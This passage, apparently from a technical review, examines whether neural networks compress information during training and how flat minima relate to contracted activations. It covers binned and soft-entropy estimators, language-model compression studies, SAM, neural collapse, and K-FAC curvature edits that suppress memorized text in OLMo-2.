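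Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for every layer and epoch, so that each bin held the same number of distinct activation values. Rescaling a layer then doesn't change the estimate. In the example above, bins that each hold one distinct value would give the correct 3 bits for tanh and 2 bits for ReLU at every weight. With fewer bins than distinct values, the estimate still depends on the chosen precision.

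They trained 50 networks for each activation function on the 2017 task. Depending on their starting weights, some ReLU networks compressed, some only gained information about the input, and some did neither. These differences mostly cancelled out in the average. Tanh networks compressed most, but several networks with activation functions that don't level off on both sides also compressed, to a lesser degree. Compression by this measure therefore doesn't require flat regions.

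A weight penalty made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training, while their test accuracy kept improving. This agrees with the two-layer linear network, in which a penalty can remove weak features entirely. But across networks, compression in the hidden layers did not correlate significantly with accuracy on new data. Only compression in the output layer did, and an accurate output layer has to discard most of the information about the input anyway. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) used another estimator and reports a result closer to the original claim, with both phases appearing in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits.

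Saturated units can also actually lose information, because computers store numbers with limited precision. If w = 5 in the example, tanh(25) and tanh(35) are so close to 1 that standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both as exactly 1. Likewise, it stores tanh(−25) and tanh(−35) as exactly −1. The unit then carries 2.5 bits instead of 3, and no later layer can recover the difference. Chelombiev and colleagues note that such ties often occur near the flat parts of an activation function.

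### Networks with built-in noise or rounding

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) used bins of different widths to estimate how much information the 2017 network kept about its input. As the bins narrowed, the estimate approached 12 bits, the full information in the 4,096 input patterns, and stayed there throughout training. In exact arithmetic, a tanh network keeps all 12 bits for almost every setting of its weights, even in its narrowest layers.

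They then asked what the binned estimate had been measuring. To make the mutual information meaningful, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during both training and use. Small amounts of noise hardly affected performance. A convolutional network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 86 with 0.2. With little noise, the hidden layers also resembled those of the network without noise.

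One of their examples is a single tanh unit with four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only the last belongs to the second class. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to the unit's output. If the unit computes tanh(0.3x), its four values are at least 0.4 apart, so the noisy output identifies the input and carries 2 bits. If it computes tanh(5x − 10), the first three values lie within 0.0001 of −1. The noise hides the differences between them, so the output reveals only the class and carries 0.81 bits. Later layers receive only the noisy value, so this network does lose the information.

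The unit lost information because it moved inputs of the same class closer together, which Goldfeld and colleagues call clustering. In their larger noisy networks, information about the input fell during training in some cases but not others, and it always tracked the amount of clustering. Networks without noise also formed clusters, and the binned estimate measured this clustering. The compression reported in 2017 was therefore a real change in the geometry of the activations, but it does not show that a noiseless network has lost information about its input. Clustering resembles activation contraction, except that it brings together inputs of the same class whether or not they start out close. Goldfeld and colleagues also found evidence that compression may not cause generalization.

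A quantized network itself rounds each activation to one of a fixed set of values, such as 256, so its mutual information can be calculated exactly. If the tanh unit in the earlier table rounded its activations to the same bins, the binned estimate would equal its actual mutual information, and the unit would lose 2 bits as its weight grew from 0.16 to 1.5. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) used quantized networks to avoid the dispute over estimators. In all their experiments, they found a fitting phase in every layer and compression in the output layer, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. These results partly support both sides, because compression can occur without measurement error but is not a general property of training.

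### Classifying without discarding anything

A network can also classify well when its design prevents it from discarding anything. Suppose the input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and a layer computes

y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + F(x₁)

where F can be any function, including a neural network. The layer is invertible, because x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₂ − F(y₁). Suppose the correct class depends on whether x₂ is greater than x₁². With F(x₁) = −x₁², the sign of y₂ gives the class, so a linear classifier now succeeds where it would have failed on the original input. The layer has made the class easy to read without losing anything about the input.

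Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built a deep image classifier, i-RevNet, from layers of this kind. It kept all the information in the image until the final step that produces the class scores, and it was about as accurate on ImageNet as comparable residual networks. A network can therefore generalize without discarding information in its hidden layers, even on a difficult task.

This leaves open what ordinary networks do, since most are not designed to be invertible. Residual networks come closer to being invertible than most. Each of their layers computes y = x + g(x), and if g always changes by less than its input does, two different inputs can't produce the same output. For example, the layer y = x + 0.5 sin x never maps two different numbers to the same value. The shortcut connection, which adds x to the output, makes it easy to keep information, but a layer can still learn g(x)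 = −x, which erases its input completely.

### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues revived the two-phase account for large language models in *Learning Is Forgetting* (2026). They studied OLMo2, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Binning every activation separately would take too much memory for models of this size, so they used an existing soft-entropy estimator.

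The estimator first scales each activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction. It then picks 100 random reference directions and divides each vector's weight among them, giving most of it to the directions that point most nearly the same way. Averaging these shares over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text sample gives one distribution over the 100 directions. If the vectors point many different ways, the distribution is spread out and its entropy is high. If p is the distribution for a layer, and p(x) is the distribution when the average includes only positions with label x, the estimate is

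I(X;Z) = H(p) − average over x of H(p(x))

Conklin and colleagues divide this by the largest possible entropy, log 100, and average it over all layers.

The true input of a language model is all the preceding text, and most long stretches of text occur only once. They therefore use shorter labels. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram and trigram levels, X and Y each cover two or three tokens. The ratio

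I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z)

is their measure of how close a model is to optimal compression, with 1 as the ideal.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose early in training and then held steady. Around the time the loss began to level off, information about the current token began a slow fall that lasted for most of the remaining training, so the ratio of next-token to current-token information rose. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the early rise, but its ratio then fluctuated and slowly moved away from 1. The comparison between sizes used trigram labels. With labels of three or four tokens, information about the following text fell along with information about the preceding text.

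Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to compress so much data. But among the Pythia models, which trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still gaining information late in training. The researchers attribute this to the amount of training data. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model enters the second phase.

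The 7-billion-parameter model's path kept the same shape with 50 reference directions instead of 100, or with text from other sources. The pattern is therefore unlikely to have come from one particular sample or setting.

### What the language-model estimate measures

Soft-entropy estimates of information can fall when no information has been lost, as can estimates based on fixed bins. For example, with two equally common tokens and two reference directions, the estimate is 0.53 bits if the first token's vector splits its weight 90–10 between the directions and the second's splits it 10–90. If the vectors move closer together, so that the splits are 60–40 and 40–60, the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. The actual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the two vectors differ and a decoder can identify the token perfectly.

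The estimate also misses many changes in the activations. The 32-billion-parameter model's activations have 5,120 dimensions, but the estimator uses only their angles to 100 random directions. A change perpendicular to all 100 has no effect on the estimate if the vector's length stays the same. The estimator will probably detect large differences between vectors, but it could easily miss a weak feature. Its first step removes any feature carried only by a vector's length.

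With token-level labels, a fall in I(X;Z) need not mean that a model has discarded more of its whole input, because the model can lose information about the current token while gaining information about the tokens before it. Conklin and colleagues found some evidence that this happens. Among models that had finished training, those that performed better had a smaller proportion of information about the current token and a larger proportion about its context.

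The ideal ratio of 1 comes from a simplified bound. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true information bottleneck limit can be lower, but they use the simpler line because they could not compute the true limit for large vocabularies. For the first feature in the earlier Gaussian example, the optimal encoder at β = 4 has a ratio of only 0.53 (0.95 bits to 1.79). The ratio for that feature never exceeds 0.8 and approaches it only as the encoder discards nearly everything, so a higher ratio doesn't always mean a better trade-off.

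For token-level labels, the ratio can exceed 1. The rule that Z can't contain more information about Y than about X holds only if Z depends on nothing but X, and a language model's activations also depend on earlier tokens. For example, in a text that alternates between two words, each chosen at random at the start, the next word is the same as the previous one and independent of the current one. A representation that stores only the previous word has 1 bit of information about the next word and none about the current word, so the ratio is infinite. Conklin and colleagues found a few models with ratios above 1 for four-token labels, which they attribute to noisy estimates from sparse data.

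The ratio might still predict performance even if it does not measure distance from optimal compression. Across 47 open models from six families, its rank correlation with average performance on six benchmarks was 0.52. The correlation was −0.38 for information about the current token and a statistically insignificant 0.08 for information about the next token. The ratio did not predict performance on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions (r = 0.07). Models from the same family often share data and training methods, so these results provide less evidence than 47 independent models would. The correlations also can't show that compression improves performance.

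The same study found a stronger correlation, r = 0.76 across the 47 models, between benchmark performance and preference information, which measures how well the activations distinguish answers that human raters preferred from answers they rejected. Better models tend to keep more of this information, so the result does not support the claim that they discard more.

### Irrelevant details near the output

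Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested more directly what models keep. They gave images to three models that accept both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. The images were either computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects or photographs. They then used linear probes to try to recover details of the image from the activations used to produce the answer.

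They also fitted probes to the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. The two highest logits normally belong to "yes" and "no". The table shows the range of accuracies across the three models.

| Detail of the image | Chance | Best hidden layer | Top two logits | Several hundred top logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in the question | 12% | 78–85% | 14% | 78–85% |
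| Size of the object in the question | 50% | 83–89% | 55–56% | 81–87% |
| Whether a photograph contains a person, when the question is about something else | 50% | 93–94% | 50% | 90–92% |

Probes usually worked best on a hidden layer in the middle of the network, but Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the last layer was typically about as good. The probes recovered the object's colour, size and material even when the question did not mention them, though somewhat less accurately than when it did. They could also estimate the number of other objects in a scene, with an average error of 0.6 to 0.7 objects in the best layer, compared with 2 for a baseline guess.

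The top two logits show that most of these details had almost no effect on the models' choice between "yes" and "no". Their absence from the top two logits doesn't mean that the network had discarded them, because they remained decodable in the last layers and were still present in the longer list of scores.

These results don't directly contradict those of Conklin and colleagues, who tracked text models during training and did not fit probes. A model's soft-entropy estimate could fall during part of training, and a probe could still recover nearly every detail. But these results do count against the idea that the later layers of a trained model keep only what the current answer requires. A defender of the information bottleneck could reply that the current answer is the wrong target, because these models also have to handle follow-up questions and many other tasks. Whether a photograph contains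 a person may therefore be relevant to what they were trained to do. Fedzechkina and colleagues say it is unclear what the target should be for a general-purpose model. But without a definite target, the theory can't predict which features such a model should discard.

They suggest that residual connections help explain why so much information survives. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels or obscures it. They cite earlier work for this explanation but did not test it, for example by comparing models with and without these connections.

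Residual connections may explain why details of the image stayed at the position where the model answers, but not why the model copied them there. The residual stream at that position starts from a piece of text, not from the image, so attention layers must have copied the details, including those that the question did not ask for.

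## Do flatter minima have more contracted activations?

Researchers can measure contraction in a noiseless network, because it depends only on how far the activations or the output move when the input changes slightly. Sharpness concerns small changes to the weights instead. The two are linked because a network's first layer multiplies its weights by its input, so a change to those weights can have the same effect on later layers as a change to the input.

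### From weights to inputs

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn this into a bound. Let the first layer compute a = Wx, let the network have one output f, and let u be the gradient of f with respect to a. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount δ raises aᵢ by δxⱼ, which changes f by uᵢxⱼδ. The gradients with respect to the weights and the input are therefore

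∇_W f = uxᵀ, with length ‖u‖‖x‖

∇ₓf = Wᵀu, with length at most ‖W‖‖u‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖

If the output hardly responds to changes in the first-layer weights W, it can respond strongly to changes in the input x only if W is large or x is small.

Sharpness enters at an exact fit. With the loss ½(f − y)², the sharpness S there is the average squared length of the gradient of f with respect to all the weights. The first-layer weights contribute only part of this, so

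average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) S

Ma and Ying compared gradients with respect to weights and inputs in fully connected networks trained on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and in VGG-11, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Across solutions, the two kinds of gradient correlated strongly, and both were small when training used a large learning rate and small batches. Ma and Ying attribute this to stability. Near a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate, each step overshoots and training moves away, so it can settle only at a flatter one.

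### Volume and maximum sensitivity

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) extends the argument to networks with N outputs, where the input gradient is a Jacobian matrix. Its N singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small input changes in N perpendicular directions. The maximum local sensitivity is the largest singular value, averaged over the training examples. The local volumetric ratio is the product of all the singular values, averaged the same way, and measures how much the network expands or shrinks a small volume. Lower values mean more contraction, so a positive correlation with sharpness means flatter networks contract more.

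With n training examples, the bounds are

maximum sensitivity ≤ ‖W‖ √(average of 1/‖x‖²) √S

volume ratio ≤ (‖W‖ᴺ/n) √(Σₓ 1/‖x‖²ᴺ) (nS/N)^(N/2)

The volume bound uses the fact that numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. The singular values of trained networks are far from equal, so the bound is loose. It also gets looser with more examples. When the network has ten outputs and all inputs have the same length, the bound contains a factor of n^4.5, where n is the number of examples. For 100 examples, this factor is a billion.

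A third measure, local dimensionality, describes how evenly the network responds to different directions. It equals (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, where the σs are the singular values, and ranges from 1 to N. The table gives all three measures for invented networks with two outputs.

| Singular values | Volume ratio | Maximum sensitivity | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
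| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 2 |

The network with singular values of 2 and 0.01 contracts volume more than the one with 0.5 and 0.5, but its maximum sensitivity is four times as high. Shrinking both values from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves the dimensionality unchanged, because dimensionality depends only on the ratios between singular values. Sharpness limits the sum of their squares, so it doesn't limit dimensionality. All of these networks keep both directions, since no singular value is zero.

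These bounds apply to the output, and extending them to a hidden layer requires an extra condition. For the last hidden layer, Chen and colleagues divide the bound by the smallest factor by which the output weights stretch a change in that layer. If the layer has more units than the network has outputs, some changes in it don't affect the output, so this factor is zero and the bound doesn't limit sensitivity. This happens in an image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of hidden units. It usually doesn't happen in a language model, because there are more possible tokens than hidden dimensions.

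### The same function at different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, object that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing its function. They prove that, for a network with one hidden layer, this rescaling can make the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any minimum arbitrarily large, provided the Hessian isn't zero.

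A network with two weights shows the problem. Its output is b·ReLU(wx), and it is trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1. Every positive pair with wb = 1 fits exactly and computes the same function. The gradient of the output with respect to (w, b) is (b, w), so the sharpness is w² + b².

| w | b | Sharpness | Output's sensitivity to input | Bound on output's sensitivity | Hidden unit's sensitivity to input |
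|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The bound holds in every row, but higher sharpness doesn't imply a more sensitive output. The output is no more sensitive at a sharpness of 100 than at a sharpness of 2. The bound also depends on the size of the first-layer weight, so the networks with w = 0.1 and w = 10 have bounds that differ by a factor of 100 even though their sharpness is equal.

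One reply is to use a measure that rescaling does not change, and Chen and colleagues analyse several. Matrix-normalized sharpness multiplies the size of each layer's weights by the square root of that layer's share of the sharpness, then adds the results. In the example this gives wb + bw, which is 2 in every row. They prove that this measure bounds a weighted sum of the output's sensitivities to each layer's input, and the bound is exact in this small network. Elementwise-adaptive sharpness multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of the weight, then adds the results, which also gives 2 in every row.

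*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues) defines a measure for one chosen layer. With a single output, relative flatness is the squared length of the layer's weights times the trace of the loss Hessian for those weights. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum. For the outgoing weight in the example, relative flatness is b²w², which is 1 in every row. The measure comes from the fact that if a layer multiplies features φ by weights w, adding Aφ to the features has the same effect as adding wA to the weights, for any matrix A. Flatness in this layer therefore describes how the loss responds to changes in the features that are proportional to their size.

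*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) changes the space instead of the measure. It treats all weights related by rescaling, or by reordering the hidden units, as a single point, and measures curvature between such points. In the two-weight network, the product q = wb identifies the point, the loss is ½(q − 1)², and the curvature is 1 in every row. The construction covers only regular networks, in which every small weight change that leaves the function unchanged is a rescaling. This excludes networks that have a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero, which is a simple way to carry a feature without using it.

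These replies answer the objection for the output's sensitivity but not for hidden activations, because the hidden unit's sensitivity varies a hundredfold across the table's rows while every invariant measure stays the same. The hidden unit's contraction at w = 0.1 also only rescales its activation, so no information is lost.

### Tests on trained networks

The bounds don't guarantee that flat networks contract more than sharp ones, so this has to be tested. Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with squared error, using learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and batches of 8, 20 and 32 images. They measured sharpness and contraction on 100 images and averaged over five sets of starting weights. Once the training loss was close to zero, sharpness, maximum sensitivity and volume fell together. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower sharpness and more contraction.

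Volume sometimes fell when sharpness did not. With a batch size of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps, but volume continued to fall. On test images, sharpness and maximum sensitivity rose during training while volume fell. Something other than sharpness must therefore also reduce volume. Local dimensionality fell as the network approached a good fit, but its later changes did not follow those in sharpness.

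They also trained 100 networks in each of three settings, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. The settings were VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, LeNet (a smaller convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and four-layer fully connected networks on FashionMNIST. Volume and maximum sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness in all three settings. Relative flatness showed no significant correlation with contraction. This flatness measure uses only the last layer's weights, whereas the output's sensitivity to the input depends on every layer.

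In the fully connected networks, maximum sensitivity correlated positively with sharpness but negatively with its own bound. The signs differ because the bound multiplies √S by a factor that depends on the size of the first-layer weights and varied from network to network. Much of the bound's looseness came from using the total sharpness in place of the first layer's share. Chen and colleagues therefore also sum the output's sensitivities to every layer's inputs. The bound on this sum uses every layer's weights and correlated positively with the sum in all three settings.

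In the largest comparison, which covered 181 pretrained vision transformers and related models, the unnormalized measures of sharpness and sensitivity did not correlate. A correlation appeared only when Chen and colleagues used elementwise-adaptive sharpness and multiplied each squared sensitivity by the squared length of the input. Even then, the MobileViT family and two FastViT models formed clusters far from the general trend. As with the language models in the previous section, models from the same family are not independent evidence.

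The theory doesn't strictly apply to these transformers, because it assumes a squared error close to zero and their developers trained them with cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues added a sigmoid function to the outputs and calculated sharpness with squared error instead. Avoiding cross-entropy made sense because it can make a network look flatter as the network becomes more sensitive.

For example, a classifier with one weight w might give the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) on the input x = 1. The sharpness of its cross-entropy loss is p(1 − p), and the sensitivity of its output wx to the input is w. When w grows from 2 to 10, sharpness falls from 0.105 to 0.000045 because the classifier becomes more confident, but its response to the input expands fivefold.

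### Lowering sharpness on purpose

The learning rate and batch size may affect activations in ways that have nothing to do with sharpness. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, targets sharpness more directly. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For small ρ, this is approximately the same as minimizing

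L + ρ‖∇L‖

where L is the loss on the current batch.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) measured feature rank, the number of principal components that account for 99% of the variance in a layer's activations. SAM reduced the feature rank of residual networks on three image data sets, and larger values of ρ reduced it more. SAM also reduced it in networks trained to match images with captions. The table compares publicly available ImageNet models of two designs, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without attention.

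| Position in the network | Transformer, standard | Transformer, SAM | Mixer, standard | Mixer, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

The Mixer's rise from 301 to 477 was the only exception among the five pairs of models that Andriushchenko and colleagues compared at these positions.

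They could trace the cause in a small network with 100 hidden ReLU units, trained to imitate a network with only three. SAM reduced the rank from 19 to 4, counting the components needed for 99.99% of the variance. At the largest ρ, only 10 of the 100 units responded to any training example. For one example with squared error, the length of the gradient is

‖∇L‖ = |f − y| √(‖h‖² + ‖x‖² Σⱼ aⱼ²)

where h is the list of hidden activations and the sum covers the outgoing weights aⱼ of the active units. The term ‖h‖² grows with every active unit, whether or not the output needs it. Each SAM update therefore contains a part that pushes the inputs of active ReLUs down, and a unit whose input becomes negative on every example switches off. The weights themselves grew larger under SAM, so this differs from the way a weight penalty removes features.

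In larger networks, the cause of the fall in rank varied. A residual network trained using SAM with ρ = 0.6 had 77% of its ReLUs active in the last block, compared with 100% under standard training. In a vision transformer, SAM did not reduce the number of active units, and most of the fall in rank came from the attention blocks.

The remaining 1% of the variance may still contain decodable features. Andriushchenko and colleagues used networks trained on one set of image classes to classify images from another set, comparing each image's activations with those of labelled examples. Training with SAM improved accuracy on the new classes even though it had lowered the rank. The improvement doesn't seem to come from low rank alone. When they forced a low rank with a narrow last layer in the caption-matching networks, the error fell from 23.3% to 22.7% in one direction of matching and rose from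 22.2% to 22.9% in the other. SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

Label noise is another way to lower sharpness. It adds a new random error to the label at every step. Chen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, with small learning rates, this favours exact fits with a low Hessian trace. The two-weight network shows how it works. If r is the prediction error at one step and η is the learning rate, gradient descent on the input x = 1 changes the weights to

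w′ = w − ηrb,  b′ = b − ηrw

Squaring and subtracting gives

w′² − b′² = (1 − η²r²)(w² − b²)

Without label noise, r goes to zero once the network fits, so the difference between the squared weights stops changing. With label noise, r keeps fluctuating and the difference shrinks towards zero. The network therefore drifts along the curve wb = 1 until the weights are roughly equal, where the exact fit is flattest. With a learning rate of 0.1 and label errors of ±0.5, the difference halves in roughly 200 to 250 steps.

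Lowering sharpness can contract or expand hidden activations, depending on the starting point. From w = 2 and b = 0.5, sharpness falls from 4.25 to about 2 and the hidden unit's sensitivity falls from 2 to about 1. From w = 0.5 and b = 2, sharpness falls by the same amount, but sensitivity rises from 0.5 to about 1.

### Neural collapse

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured rank in the third of four blocks of their residual networks, because in the last block even standard training tends to reduce the rank to about the number of classes. This reduction is part of neural collapse, which often occurs late in classifier training. In full neural collapse, all training examples of a class have the same activations in the last hidden layer. The class averages are equally far from each other, the output weights for each class point towards its average, and the network assigns each example to the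 class with the nearest average.

Full collapse would discard every difference between training images of the same class, but actual networks only approach it, so small differences may remain decodable. Chen and colleagues regard the connection between their bounds and collapse as an open question. The bounds cover small changes around a single input, while collapse involves whole classes, whose members can be far apart.

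Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, separate collapse from flatness using grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples rises long after it has memorized the training set. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. To measure collapse, they divided the variation within classes by the squared distance between class averages, so lower values mean more collapse. This measure began to fall while the network was still only memorizing. Relative flatness, which is higher for sharper minima, stayed high until accuracy on new examples began to rise.

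They then changed each property experimentally. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded variation within classes and closeness between classes. This prevented collapse, but accuracy and relative flatness stayed about the same. So by this measure, a flat minimum doesn't require the examples of a class to have similar activations.

One test of flatness trained networks with a term that rewarded high relative flatness, which pushed them towards sharp solutions because this measure is higher for sharper minima. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed low until the term was removed at epoch 200 and then recovered, while relative flatness fell from about 2,210 to 1.9. When the term was left in place, accuracy ended at around 60% instead of 78%. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it ended at 38% instead of 43%.

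Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization. The transformer result is weak support, since accuracy fell by only five percentage points. The intervention also changed more than flatness. As they acknowledge, cross-entropy makes predictions more certain, while the added term works only when predictions are uncertain. This conflict may explain the lower accuracy. After removing the term, they also used standard regularization to help the networks recover.

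They also prove that neural collapse leads to low relative flatness. In their bound, k is the number of classes, M is the distance of each class average from the overall average, and λ sets the size of the output weights:

relative flatness ≤ λ²k³M⁴ e⁻ᶻ / (1 + (k − 1)e⁻ᶻ)², where z = λM²k/(k − 1)

With ten classes and M = 1, raising λ from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from 1.5 to 0.00009. The hidden activations are equally collapsed in both cases, and only the confidence of the predictions changes, as in the one-weight classifier above. A network that classifies every training example correctly but hasn't collapsed can also lower its relative flatness by enlarging its output weights.

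## What low-curvature weight directions store in trained models

Sharpness is the total curvature across all weight directions, so it can't show what any one direction does. To find out, researchers split a trained weight matrix into components, order them by curvature, remove some and test what the model can still do.

### Estimating curvature in a large model

A 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 16 million weights, and their Hessian has 256 trillion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) replaces this Hessian with two matrices of 16 million entries each.

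Let h be the activations that enter the layer and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wh. As in the first section, the curvature along a weight direction uvᵀ is the average of a product, which for the Fisher matrix is (v·h)²(u·g)². K-FAC treats the two factors as independent and multiplies their averages:

average of (v·h)²(u·g)² ≈ (vᵀAv)(uᵀGu)

A is the average of hhᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ. The method computes the gradients using labels sampled from the model's predictions, as the Fisher matrix requires, so it needs no labelled data.

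If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the estimated curvature along uvᵀ is λμ. Every weight matrix is a sum of such components:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Suppose G has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 2 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. An edit that keeps 60% of the total curvature selects components in descending order of curvature until their curvatures add up to at least 7.2. It therefore keeps the components with curvatures 6 and 3, and sets the coefficients c of the other two to zero.

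This ranking ignores the size of the coefficients, but a fairly flat component can still matter a lot if its coefficient is large. In the quadratic approximation, removing a component raises the loss by ½λμc², where λμ is its curvature and c is its coefficient. Removing a component with curvature 2 and coefficient 3 would raise the loss by 9, while removing one with curvature 6 and coefficient 0.5 would raise it by only 0.75.

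The independence assumption can also fail. If (v·h)² and (u·g)² are each 4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4. The true value is 8 if both are large on the same inputs, and 0 if they are never large together. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes a refinement, EK-FAC, that corrects for this, and notes that K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. According to *LSVD* (2026), K-FAC may overestimate the curvature of one layer and underestimate that of another, which distorts any ranking that mixes components from different layers. Ranking each matrix's components separately avoids that problem, but doesn't prevent errors among the components of the same matrix.

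### Sharp for one example, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used K-FAC to look for the weights that store memorized training data. They expected to find memorized content in the low-curvature directions, although earlier studies had found high curvature at memorized examples. The two are compatible because K-FAC averages over the data, and a direction with high curvature for one example can have low curvature on average.

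A network might use one weight direction for three training examples, plus a separate direction for each example that it uses only to recall that example.

| Direction | Curvature on example 1 | On example 2 | On example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Private to example 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Private to example 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Private to example 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

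The loss on each example curves most along that example's private direction, but averaged over examples, the loss curves twice as much along the shared direction as along any private one.

Averaging spreads curvature over more directions. Merullo and colleagues write that the private directions largely cancel in the average, but Fisher curvature is never negative, so it can't literally cancel. In the table, the private directions together hold 9 of the 15 units of average curvature. An edit that kept 60% of the total would keep the shared direction and one private direction, so the network would still recall one of the three examples.

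The contrast with earlier work also comes partly from different definitions of curvature. Merullo and colleagues note that two of the studies they cite on sharpness at memorized examples measured curvature with respect to the input, which involves a different Hessian.

In a classifier, the steepest shared directions correspond to the classes. Sagun and colleagues had observed that the number of unusually large Hessian eigenvalues often equals the number of classes. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced these eigenvalues to averages of gradients. For every training example, Papyan considered the gradient for each label the example could have had, and grouped the gradients by true class and possible label. With C classes, the spectrum then divides as follows:

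| Source in the gradients | Number of eigenvalues | With ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everything | 1, the largest | 1 |
| Differences between true classes | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between possible labels within a true class | C(C − 1), smaller | 90 |
| Differences between examples in the same group | The remaining bulk | All others |

Papyan checked this by removing each source from the matrix, which made the matching eigenvalues disappear. The steepest directions therefore reflect what the examples of a class have in common. Anything the weights store about a single example beyond its class should mostly lie in the flatter bulk.

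### Removing low-curvature components from a language model

Merullo and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of text, then edited three of the model's 32 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In two weight matrices in each edited layer, they kept the components that made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

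They compared this edit with two others. Singular-value truncation removes the smallest components of a weight matrix without using information about the loss. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given list of sequences.

The main test used passages of training text that the model had memorized. The model saw 64 tokens and had to reproduce the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous quotations, none of which were used to prepare the edits, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

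| | Original model | K-FAC edit | Singular-value truncation | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

If small deviations from the original wording also count as recitation, the K-FAC figures rise to 8.8% and 23.8%. The paper says the tested training passages were separate from those used to tune the edits, but Goodfire's summary describes them as passages the methods had trained on. This uncertainty does not apply to the quotations.

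The rise in perplexity corresponds to a loss increase of 0.18 nats per token. The loss was therefore flat along the removed components only for small steps, and setting them to zero is a large step.

The edit also suppressed memorized text without fully erasing it. When Merullo and colleagues shifted where the prompt began, the edited model's exact recitations grew from an average of 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

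### Which abilities the edit damaged

The edited model kept very different shares of its original performance on different tasks:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
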